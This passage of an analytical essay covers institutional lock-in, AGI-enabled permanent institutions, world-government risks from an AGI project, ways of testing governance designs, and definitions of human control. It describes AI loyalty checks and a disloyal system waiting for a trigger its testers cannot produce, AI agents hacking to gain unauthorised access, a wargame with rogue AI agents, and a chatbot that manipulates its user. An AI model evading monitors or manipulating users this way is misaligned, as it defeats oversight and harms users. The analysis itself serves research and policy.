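There is some doubt about whether flexibility helps constitutions last. The researchers estimated how easy each constitution was to amend from its written procedure. But Ginsburg and Melton later found in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015) that formal procedures did not reliably predict how often countries amended their constitutions, so political habits may matter more. Individual cases are also inconclusive. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton credit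 flexibility for the 200-year life of Norway's constitution, at a time when only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had lasted even 100 years. But the US constitution is older and very hard to amend, and it has lasted partly because judges keep reinterpreting it.

### How AI could make an institution permanent

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence could remove most of the causes that have ended past institutions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They think people could use it to build an institution that pursued almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. This would be an extreme form of lock-in, in which a previously open future narrows to a few likely outcomes.

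The first step is to store the institution's goals. A written text preserves only part of what its writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about new technology. An AGI system could question an institution's founders about a great many difficult cases, and then serve as a record of what they wanted. Copying protects that record from random damage. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

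Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by repeating each step on several machines and carrying forward the most common answer. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as much hardware per step as one with a million. All this assumes that errors are independent. But a meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy in it, so the institution would also keep copies in many distant places.

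Next, somebody has to interpret the goals. When a case is unclear, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system, tells it the facts and asks for a ruling. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. Since a ruling may depend on how the facts are presented, the institution would brief many copies in different ways and have them compare their conclusions.

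Other AI systems then carry out the rulings, doing the work of soldiers, police and officials. These systems have to be aligned with the institution's goals, which Finnveden and colleagues argue is easier than solving the general alignment problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and an institution that could ban faster rivals could use slow and expensive methods. Its founders might also accept an imperfect match with their own values, since the alternative is to trust generations of heirs.

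Systems that learn on the job might still change their goals, so the institution has to keep checking their loyalty. It would often reset them to a tested state, have less experienced copies approve their plans, and put them through simulated crises. A disloyal system might wait for a signal that it could recognise but its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a very large number. The institution would therefore supervise any system that received an unprecedented input, and examine its internal computations for disloyal intentions.

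The last step is to prevent disruption from outside. With copies of everything around the world, the institution would survive any local disaster. Energy sources that don't depend on sunlight would keep it running through years of darkness after a giant asteroid impact. It would watch potential opponents closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling unclaimed parts of space.

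### Would the goals really stay the same?

The argument depends on two demanding conditions. Alignment has to work, and the institution needs uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one or that it would be good, since it could protect human rights or preserve terrible values equally well.

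They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less certain that an AI system's goals would stay stable, and admit that they cannot "identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions spread throughout a person's thinking. If an AI system's values were like that, learning new facts could shift them. The system might also learn that the concepts in its goal no longer fit the world.

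They mainly reply that the institution can rely on resets and majority votes among many copies. These would protect against random changes, but an argument might persuade every copy that heard it. In that case, they say, the institution could avoid the argument, ban the branch of philosophy that led to it or, at the extreme, halt all technological and social progress. They also concede that everyone who reflects for long enough might reach similar values, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different ones. These replies make stability more plausible, but an institution that used the more extreme measures could not discover that its founders were wrong.

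A more general objection is that history has always been in flux. Forethought answers with the example of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. The ball stops because of friction, so the comparison works only if something will slow history down. The candidates are immortal rulers, an end to new inventions and the dominance of one group. None of these exists yet, so the example illustrates a settled future but gives little reason to expect one.

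Rivalry between institutions might also keep the future open to change. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would compete, continuing something like natural selection. This seems likely if none of them dominates and attack remains practical. But the paper points out that star systems may be so much easier to defend than to conquer that each owner could keep its territory indefinitely.

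Rulers could gain a permanent hold on power in stages, securing it for 10 years, using that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Longer periods alone would not make their power permanent. If each period carried a 10 per cent risk of failure, the rulers would have a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten periods, and would almost certainly fail eventually. If the risk began at 10 per cent and halved each time, they would have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Even rulers who eventually failed could do enormous damage, because ten periods add up to more than 10,000 years.

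### Resisting change and resisting capture

An institution that is hard to change preserves its founders' mistakes along with their achievements, but one that is easy to change is also easy to capture. Presidential term limits in Latin America show both problems. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. Decades later, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again. Elkins and colleagues count the 1934 constitution as having ended and the amended ones as having survived, although the term limit failed in every case. Their statistics therefore measure how long a constitution lasts, which can differ from how long it restrains those in power.

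Mexico did better. Its 1917 constitution limits presidents to one term, and none has managed to stay longer. Elkins and colleagues attribute this mostly to Mexicans' great respect for the document.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is a sensible aim because it would let the institution last and still be changed. But somebody has to define what counts as a valid vote, and anyone who can alter that definition controls everything else. There are four common ways to handle this problem.

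One option is to entrench only the amendment procedure, so that everything else can change as long as people follow it. This can fail if a smaller majority can amend the procedure itself, as happened in Hungary. Its old constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the rules for preparing a new one, but two-thirds could amend any article, including the one that contained this requirement. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's alliance won about 53 per cent of the list vote and just over two-thirds of the seats. It deleted the four-fifths requirement and, in 2011, adopted a new constitution.

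The drafters could have protected the four-fifths rule with a second four-fifths rule, but the second rule would have needed protection too. They could have ended this regress by making the rule apply to itself, but a mistake in the rule would then have been as hard to correct as anything else it protected. A party that won four-fifths of the seats even once could also have rewritten the rule to shut everyone else out.

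Somebody also has to enforce the top rule. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to agree to an amendment. The drafters of 1787 ignored this and let their new constitution take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned amendments until 1838, but the country replaced it in 1831. These rules lost their force once enough people stopped obeying them. If loyal AI systems enforced the top rule, people could no longer escape it this way, and whoever could give those systems orders would have control.

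Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that, coincidentally, only half of constitutions last longer than that. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends sunset clauses of perhaps 20 years for major new laws and institutions.

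The time before a law expires could also depend on how much computing the world does. Suppose a law expires once total computing since it took effect reaches 20 times the first year's amount. If use stayed level, the law would last 20 years. If use doubled every year, it would expire during the fifth year. The law would therefore expire sooner when AI was advancing quickly, but people would need a reliable measure of computing worldwide.

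A sunset clause lets a minority end an institution by refusing to renew it. But if the institution continues until people agree on a replacement, those in charge have a reason to delay agreement.

In Norway, politicians propose a constitutional amendment soon after one general election and cannot vote on it until after the next, according to The Local. This gives voters a chance to remove a majority that wants to change the rules in its own favour. But Norwegian elections are four years apart, which is too long to wait if a problem doubles every few months. A better design for rapid change would set different delays for different kinds of decision. For example, officials could suspend an AI system at once but would have to wait for an election before giving one permanent authority.

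In *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), the writer Stewart Brand describes civilisation as a set of layers, often called pace layers. Fashion and commerce change fastest, followed by infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. People experiment in the fast layers, while the slow ones provide stability. Legal systems have layers too, since a minister can change a regulation more easily than a parliament can amend the constitution. Germany's constitution of 1871 put too much in the slow layer, devoting 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph.

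Layering allows frequent corrections without putting basic rights at risk every time. But a change in a fast layer can alter the effect of a rule in a slow one. For example, a guarantee of one vote for each person means little if an ordinary law can decide which digital minds count as persons. The slow layer therefore has to include the definitions its rules depend on, which makes it longer and gives it more provisions that can go out of date.

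### A project board that becomes a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an institution could become permanent almost by accident. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions its systems follow. The simplest choice is the project's governing board, which could settle unclear cases and change the systems' constitution. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly all of the economy, build an army and disarm every other country. The board could then govern the world, even though governments or investors had set it up to manage a research project.

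The project could still give power away, but only by choice. It is more likely to reach this position the faster the intelligence explosion is, the longer it lasts and the less the project depends on outsiders. Other countries might prevent this by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. Forethought thinks the scenario is worth taking seriously and asks what it would imply for the project's design. Its answers are tentative and cover only this scenario, not everything a government should consider.

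Forethought would prefer a project run by governments, because nobody designed company boards to hold political power. It would also prefer several governments to one, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it. To see how much this could help, suppose that each of five governments has a 10 per cent chance of supporting a harmful change to the AI systems' instructions, and a 10 per cent chance of opposing a necessary one.

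| Who must agree | Harmful change passes | Necessary change fails |
|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Among the five governments, requiring more of them to agree protects better against capture but makes mistakes harder to correct. Requiring agreement from three of the five, rather than relying on one government, improves both protection and correction, so dividing power can reduce the trade-off as well as shift the balance between them. This depends on the governments making mistakes independently, which they would not do if all five relied on the same AI adviser or followed the most powerful member.

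A joint project would also be more powerful. It could include every country that makes essential chipmaking equipment, so outsiders would have less to threaten it with. Sharing control therefore makes the project more likely to become a world government, but makes that government less likely to be a dictatorship. Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible promises that their sovereignty is safe. Otherwise, they might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

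Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over a project that includes all countries, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. The survey strengthens the case for excluding some governments, but doing so would leave most of the world's people without a vote in a body that might rule them.

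The coalition would weight votes so that small countries did not have too much power, and fix them so that no country could gain votes by increasing its population, whether biological or digital. Suppose country A has 300 million people and 75 per cent of the votes, and country B has 100 million people and 25 per cent. If B then grew to 900 million, population-based voting would give it 75 per cent and control of the project. With fixed votes, A would stay in control, but each of its citizens would have nine times the voting power of a citizen of B. Forethought acknowledges this tension. The members could instead limit how quickly the weights change. At one percentage point a year, B would need 50 years to go from 25 to 75 per cent, which would give A time to object but leave B's citizens under-represented for decades.

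Finally, Forethought wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years. People could then design the permanent version with help from advanced AI. The model is Intelsat, the international satellite network. Its members began under interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating definitive ones five years later and brought them into force in 1973. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. The United States gave up voting power under the definitive agreements, which limited every member to 40 per cent of the votes. Its representative, the company Comsat, had started with about 61 per cent.

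But Intelsat never gave the United States the power to disarm the other members. An AGI project might, and its board could then ignore the renegotiation date. To make the date binding, the members would have to act while they could still check one another. They could train the project's AI systems to stop obeying the interim board on that date unless, say, four of the five governments had approved a successor. The members would also have to keep the board from retraining the systems on its own, and to decide in advance what the systems should do if no successor won that approval.

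## Can a design be tested against a change nobody can describe?

The members of a joint AGI project could agree on a date for renegotiation, but they couldn't know what the world would look like when it arrived. Anyone who designs an institution for an intelligence explosion has this problem, and a critic could use it to argue that the whole goal is ill-defined:

1. A guarantee has to name the disturbances it covers.
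2. A singularity is by definition beyond prediction, so nobody can name the disturbances it will bring.
3. Therefore no guarantee against a singularity has any definite content.

The argument succeeds if "singularity" means a point beyond which prediction fails. Nobody could say how to fairly test a promise that a licensing board will stay in control after that point.

The argument fails if "singularity" means that progress becomes ten times faster, because most disturbances would then be of familiar kinds, just more frequent. A licensing agency could find out this year how it would cope with ten times as many applications by giving one team ten times its normal workload for a month.

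An intelligence explosion would probably bring familiar problems at high speed and also some surprises. The surprises are hard to plan for. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that any route to disaster people can already describe in detail does not take a superhuman mind to discover. A list of imagined disturbances therefore tends to leave out the ones that only a superintelligence would think of. Expertise may not help much in predicting them. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

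A designer can partly avoid this difficulty by specifying the effects of a disturbance instead of its cause. A hospital's emergency generator starts when the mains supply fails, whether the cause is a storm or an unforeseen kind of cyberattack. An agency could similarly promise to keep working if half its staff were absent for a month, or if it could no longer trust any electronic message. Such a promise is specific but doesn't require a forecast. But an effect can also be larger than anyone imagined. A careful planner in 1935 might have prepared for the loss of a factory or a port, but probably not for a single aircraft destroying a city.

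### Is capability one quantity?

Even "ten times faster" needs a quantity that grows, and critics doubt that intelligence is one. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and mostly criticizes the claim that it will grow explosively. But he asks for a clearer definition when the claimed increases are very large. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, and it is hard to say what that would mean. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

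Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, though. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. A program that improves from 2,000 to 2,400 and then to 2,800 points has made two equal gains in rating, but its odds against an opponent rated 2,000 have grown exponentially, from even to about 10 to 1 and then to about 100 to 1. The lack of an agreed scale is therefore as much a problem for Thorstad's argument about linear gains as it is for people who predict an explosion.

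In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale, and that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. In their account, AI systems first become more capable, then gain power, and only then might people lose control of them. They expect capabilities to keep rising, so they want to use audits, monitoring, limits on access and devices that stop malfunctioning systems to prevent capable AI from gaining too much power.

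This advice is useful to designers because an inspector can check what a system has access to without measuring its intelligence. But capability and power are not fully separate, because a system that is good enough at hacking can gain access nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can also do without a scale of intelligence. *Rebooting the Singularity* restates the hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will begin once AI systems can contribute to AI research. A guarantee could likewise refer to particular AI abilities, such as the ability to self-copy or design a virus. Designers would then have many more cases to test. Ten abilities at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, so designers would have to group them, perhaps by their effects on the institution.

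### Resilience as the aim

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners had redesigned their factories around production lines. But the two authors admit they could be wrong and don't think probabilities can settle the matter. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record nor rules like these, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

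Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turned out to be false. Their overall aim is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep its essential functions. Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would be useful in almost any future. Other measures, such as releasing powerful models openly, would promote resilience if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

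Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation delays access by only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. A single discovery that made training cheaper could also defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with no other defence. They would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software.

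Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition will be rough and that resilience requires cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at. They expect gradual economic change mainly because organisations adopt AI slowly, but they also say that attackers don't have to wait for this process, so it offers little reassurance about attacks. Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from, so it doesn't remove the need to name disturbances. A country that recovers quickly from a power cut might never recover from an engineered pandemic.

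### A scenario instead of a forecast

Allenby (2021), in *Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity*, suggests treating the singularity as a scenario. Planners would ask what to do if it happened, without claiming that it will. They could then prepare without first settling whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

Allenby also lists signs by which people could recognise the early stages, including accelerating technology, failing institutions, psychological stress and governments that retreat into fantasy. In 2021 he found that all of them were already present. The list is a poor test, because somebody in 1848 or 1933 could have seen most of the same signs. A scenario is useful only if it contains details that a design could fail to handle, such as a date, the number of AI systems and what they can do.

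Planners also need scenarios that differ from one another. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes one in which a shortage of data limits AI to narrow uses. Building an institution that is useful only in an intelligence explosion would be an expensive mistake in that future.

### The time that experiments take

Physical limits, such as the length of a drug trial, can also shorten the list of disturbances. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

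Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this limit. An agent has a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r would lead to progress, and it tests one after another. Its intelligence β is the probability that it picks out the best hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a productive choice is then

π = β + (1 − β) · r

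Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a β of 0.9 and a regular one 0.1. Each test takes the same time for both agents. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the superintelligent agent chooses a productive one 91 per cent of the time and the regular agent 19 per cent, so the superintelligent agent advances 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

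Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence. The superintelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the regular one. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

Luuk also added a wait for authorisation to some steps, which reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital scenario from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Mandatory delays remove more of an agent's advantage when it wastes little time. If one agent needs 10 days and another needs 90, the first is nine times as fast. If both also have to wait 10 days for a permit, they need 20 and 100 days, and the first is only five times as fast.

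A limit like this could make a guarantee concrete. If a new weapon takes at least 20 experiments in a row and each lasts two weeks, nobody can have it in less than 40 weeks. A regulator whose correction delay is shorter than that has time to act if she notices the first experiment.

The ninefold ceiling follows from the values Luuk chose for β, so it shouldn't be taken as a fact about superintelligence. With the lowest value in the study, 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000. The fixed time for each test is also an assumption, since automated laboratories could run many experiments at once. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones, which suggests that some limits will remain but nobody can list them yet.

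Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest where tests run at computer speed, as in hacking or electronic payments. Luuk's remedy is to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or several people's approval before a critical action. This would also slow down legitimate users, and Luuk expects commercial pressure against it.

### Choosing a design that does acceptably everywhere

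Planners can also list many possible futures and look for a design that does acceptably in all of them. This is the idea behind robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use computer models to test a policy in many futures, find the ones in which it fails, revise it and test it again. They don't have to agree on how likely each future is. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States try to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep as many options open as possible, instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it down.

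Here is an invented example with three designs. The fast agency acts quickly on what companies report. Strict licensing requires approval to run a large AI system and includes inspections of data centres. The backup plan provides spare systems and manual procedures for power, payments and hospitals. Each design gets a score from 0 (disaster) to 100 in four scenarios.

| Design | AI progress stalls | Progress is ten times faster | AI agents launch a cyberattack | A company hides a dangerous system | Average | Worst |
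|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agency | 95 | 90 | 70 | 5 | 65 | 5 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| Backup plan | 80 | 50 | 85 | 25 | 60 | 25 |

The fast agency has the best average score, but it fails almost completely if a company hides a system. If the minimum acceptable score is 40, only strict licensing is acceptable in every scenario. Assuming the other three scenarios are equally likely, a planner who trusted probability estimates would still choose the fast agency unless she put the chance of a hidden system above 37 per cent. She would have good reason to choose licensing if she didn't trust such estimates.

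"Robust" can also mean that people will never greatly regret their choice. Regret is the difference between a design's score and the best score available in the same scenario. The fast agency's largest regret is 55, because it scores 5 against a hidden system, where licensing scores 60. Licensing also has a largest regret of 55, in the scenario where progress stalls. The backup plan is the most robust by this standard, because its largest regret is 40.

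The table is most useful for finding weaknesses to repair. Suppose surprise inspections would raise the fast agency's score against a hidden system from 5 to 45 but lower its score by 10 points in every other scenario. Its average would rise to 67.5 and its worst score to 45. Both would be higher than those of any original design.

The choice still depends on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose somebody adds a fifth, in which the government uses its powers to hold back every company except a favoured one, and the three original designs score 60, 0 and 70. Strict licensing now has the lowest worst score, and the backup plan has the highest. Robust decision-making removes the need to agree on probabilities, but it doesn't answer the objection from unpredictability, because a design can be robust only against futures that somebody has included.

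### What crisis games have found

Games in which people act out a crisis could be one source of scores for a real table. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about competition to develop advanced AI. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the game's designers turned a freeform version into a tabletop game in September 2019, adapted it for online play during the pandemic, and in 2023 added a "policy tree" that reflected new research on governing AI. The study draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games. They report that races between players were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain.

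These are facilitators' impressions of a game they helped develop, so they are better as a source of ideas than as measurements. The policy tree also illustrates a general limit of testing designs with a game. Knowledge about AI policy changed so much between 2019 and 2023 that the designers added a major new part, and a design that had done well in the older version would not have faced the newer options.

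RAND has run the largest series of games on AGI. Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now refers to hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Across the four runs, 50 people played senior US officials advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

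In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and try to forestall a move against Taiwan. If they suspected an AI system acting alone, they would need China's help at once to stop it from spreading. They could hardly do both. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

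The players found a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. They also realised that they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could switch off some of them without switching off all. These findings are useful because officials can list critical systems and test the switches now.

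But the exercise did not test how institutions cope with rapid technological change. The organisers set it 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that technology and world politics were much the same as today. They also didn't compare designs. To do that, they would have had to give some groups working off-switches and a prepared plan, give others neither, and see which did better.

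Such a comparison would take many games. Suppose one design fails in half of its games and another in a quarter. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 58 games with each design, or 116 in all. That is more than twice the number Girven reported for all nine scenarios together. Detecting a smaller difference would take far more games.

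In another RAND exercise, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025, *Infinite Potential*) found that players' advice depended on how they defined AGI, and therefore on how much time they thought they had. So vague terms can change what officials recommend in a crisis, and governments could avoid some of that confusion by agreeing on definitions beforehand. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026, *Infinite Potential*) ran a scenario called Viral Uplift, which led to proposals for biological early-warning systems and better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. RAND plans to look for patterns across its scenarios. If a measure proved useful in most of them, that would be some evidence that it is robust.

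### Simulated institutions

Computer simulations are much cheaper than games with officials, and researchers can repeat them hundreds of times with a single rule changed. Luuk's comparison of simulations with and without authorisation delays is a simple example, although the simulated agents follow a formula and never try to get around the rule.

Other researchers simulate small societies with language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had groups of AI agents share a resource, such as a fishery, that would collapse if they took too much. They tested 15 models, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents overused it more when they couldn't talk to one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group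 without those powers. Some ordinary language models cooperated well, while models trained to reason at length often contributed little and benefited from what others contributed.

These experiments can show that a rule fails with a certain kind of agent before anyone adopts it. They are weaker evidence about rules for people, since a language model doesn't have to support a family and may know from its training how such games are supposed to go. The difference between the two kinds of model also suggests that a test of one generation may not apply to the next, because newer models may behave differently under the same rules. During an intelligence explosion, the next generation could arrive within weeks.

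All these tests also share the limit that Nielsen describes, because no game or simulation contains a technology that its designers didn't imagine. A war game in 1930, for example, would not have included the atomic bomb. RAND's analysts decided what the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency would do, so the players never faced an opponent cleverer than those analysts. Language models can surprise the people who run a simulation, but only with actions that the simulation allows.

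Designers therefore learn more from a failed test than from a successful one. If an agency can't stop a cyberattack that RAND's analysts thought up, it is unlikely to stop a superintelligence. If it does stop the attack, it has shown only that it can handle that attack and others like it. Organisers can test a somewhat wider range of crises by having outsiders write them and by testing effects without specifying a cause. For example, they could cut off an agency's computers for three days without warning and see whether its staff could still order a shutdown.

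## Who is to stay in control, and of what?

The goal "remain controllable" doesn't specify who the controllers are or what they control. Even if an agency could order a shutdown with its computers cut off, a critic could still ask whose order should count and what it should be able to change. This omission is a second reason to call the goal ill-defined, besides the difficulty of listing disturbances. W and X are still blank in the guarantee form, and different ways of filling them in call for incompatible designs.

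### Control by whom?

Suppose a president cancels an election and tells the army's AI systems to keep order. The systems should obey if the goal is to keep present officials in control, but refuse if the goal is to keep present citizens in control.

Keeping present citizens in control can also conflict with keeping future citizens in control. For example, 80 per cent of voters might approve a hundred-year ban on digital minds and want AI systems to enforce it. Today's voters keep control of the matter only if nobody can repeal the ban, which would leave their grandchildren without control over it. A country's citizens might also vote for an AI project that endangers everyone. Humanity as a whole would be in control only if people abroad could stop the project.

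Humanity also has no procedure for deciding what it wants, and the choice of procedure can determine the result. Suppose the world consists of three equal blocs that rank three policies on AI development:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause | Slow down | Continue |
| B | Slow down | Continue | Pause |
| C | Continue | Pause | Slow down |

Two out of three blocs prefer pausing to slowing down, two prefer slowing down to continuing, and two prefer continuing to pausing. Whichever policy wins, a majority would rather have another one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

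The phrase "human control" leaves these questions open, and a dictatorship satisfies it. In 2025 an international group of AI experts defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control". By that definition, control would not be lost if one person commanded every AI system in the world, even if she had seized them in a coup. The experts presumably wanted only to contrast people with machines, but then human control is just one requirement among several, and a design that meets it may still be terrible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* concludes that one always has to specify who is in control and at what level, since one group can lose control while another keeps it.

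### Control of what?

Control could mean at least three things: that the controllers can veto decisions, that outcomes track their wishes, or that they understand and endorse the decisions.

An AI system decides two million claims a year for a national benefits agency. The minister may reverse any decision. She reversed a few at first, but the system's decision proved better than hers each time, and she no longer reverses any.

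By the veto definition she is in control, since people can have a power without using it. But her reason for not using it is troubling. Suppose she would decide 80 per cent of claims correctly, the system decides 99 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the system is right 96 per cent of the time, so she should defer if she knows nothing else about the case. But if she always defers, she corrects none of the 20,000 claims the system gets wrong each year, including the 16,000 she would have decided correctly.

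If she never reverses a decision, she also stops learning whether the system's advice is still better. Independent reviewers could decide a random sample of claims to find out. Even if they found no mistakes in 1,000 claims, the error rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 6,000 claims a year.

Now suppose control means that outcomes track people's wishes. If the agency pays the right people promptly, it may do well by this definition, and would do no better if the minister intervened. But she may want to save money while claimants want larger payments. The definition also doesn't require the system to follow orders. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out whether he would be better off ending the conversation, and then does the opposite of what he says. The chatbot stops when he needs it to, but he has no say in whether it does.

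They also analyse a better test, which is whether people would still be better off with the system than without it if they changed their minds. The chatbot fails this test if its user comes to want it simply to obey. For the benefits agency, one could ask whether payments to carers would double next month if parliament voted to double them.

The third definition is the hardest to satisfy. If nobody can explain why the system refused a particular claim, the minister endorses the system's record rather than its decisions. Many ordinary agencies would also fail a strict version of this test, because few people understand an entire benefits code. A milder version would require the agency to give each claimant a reason she could understand and challenge.

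| Definition of control | Is the minister in control? | Design it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Power to veto | Yes, at least formally | Hold each decision back long enough for her to reverse it |
| Outcomes track wishes | Yes, if the system serves the right people's wishes | Let people overrule the system only when this improves outcomes |
| People understand and endorse decisions | No | Use simpler rules, even if they produce more mistakes |

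These designs conflict, since holding decisions back makes claimants wait for their money, and simpler rules give some of them the wrong amount.

A power to reverse decisions can also fail in practice. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because an algorithm had selected their applications for checks. Officials could have reversed these decisions, but the harm continued for years, and the government resigned over it in 2021. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts and reports that as AI agents prove useful, people check their results less critically and gradually hand over authority without meaning to. Although this is expert judgement rather than measurement, it describes the minister well.

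### Meaningful human control

The most developed attempt to say more than "a human can intervene" began with autonomous weapons. Campaigners and diplomats wanted "meaningful human control" over them, so that a person pressing a button without knowing what it did would not count. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out:

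- Tracking: the system of people and AI responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

Tracking resembles the second definition of control, and tracing resembles the third. Meaningful human control requires both. The two philosophers, quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), write that a system whose actions nobody understands and endorses is not under such control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be.

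Tracing does little to settle who is in control, though. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that only some of the people involved need to meet the conditions. One engineer at the company that supplies the benefits system could therefore satisfy tracing, even if the minister understood nothing. This may be enough to hold somebody responsible for a mistake, which is much of what the two philosophers wanted, but it is not enough for democratic control.

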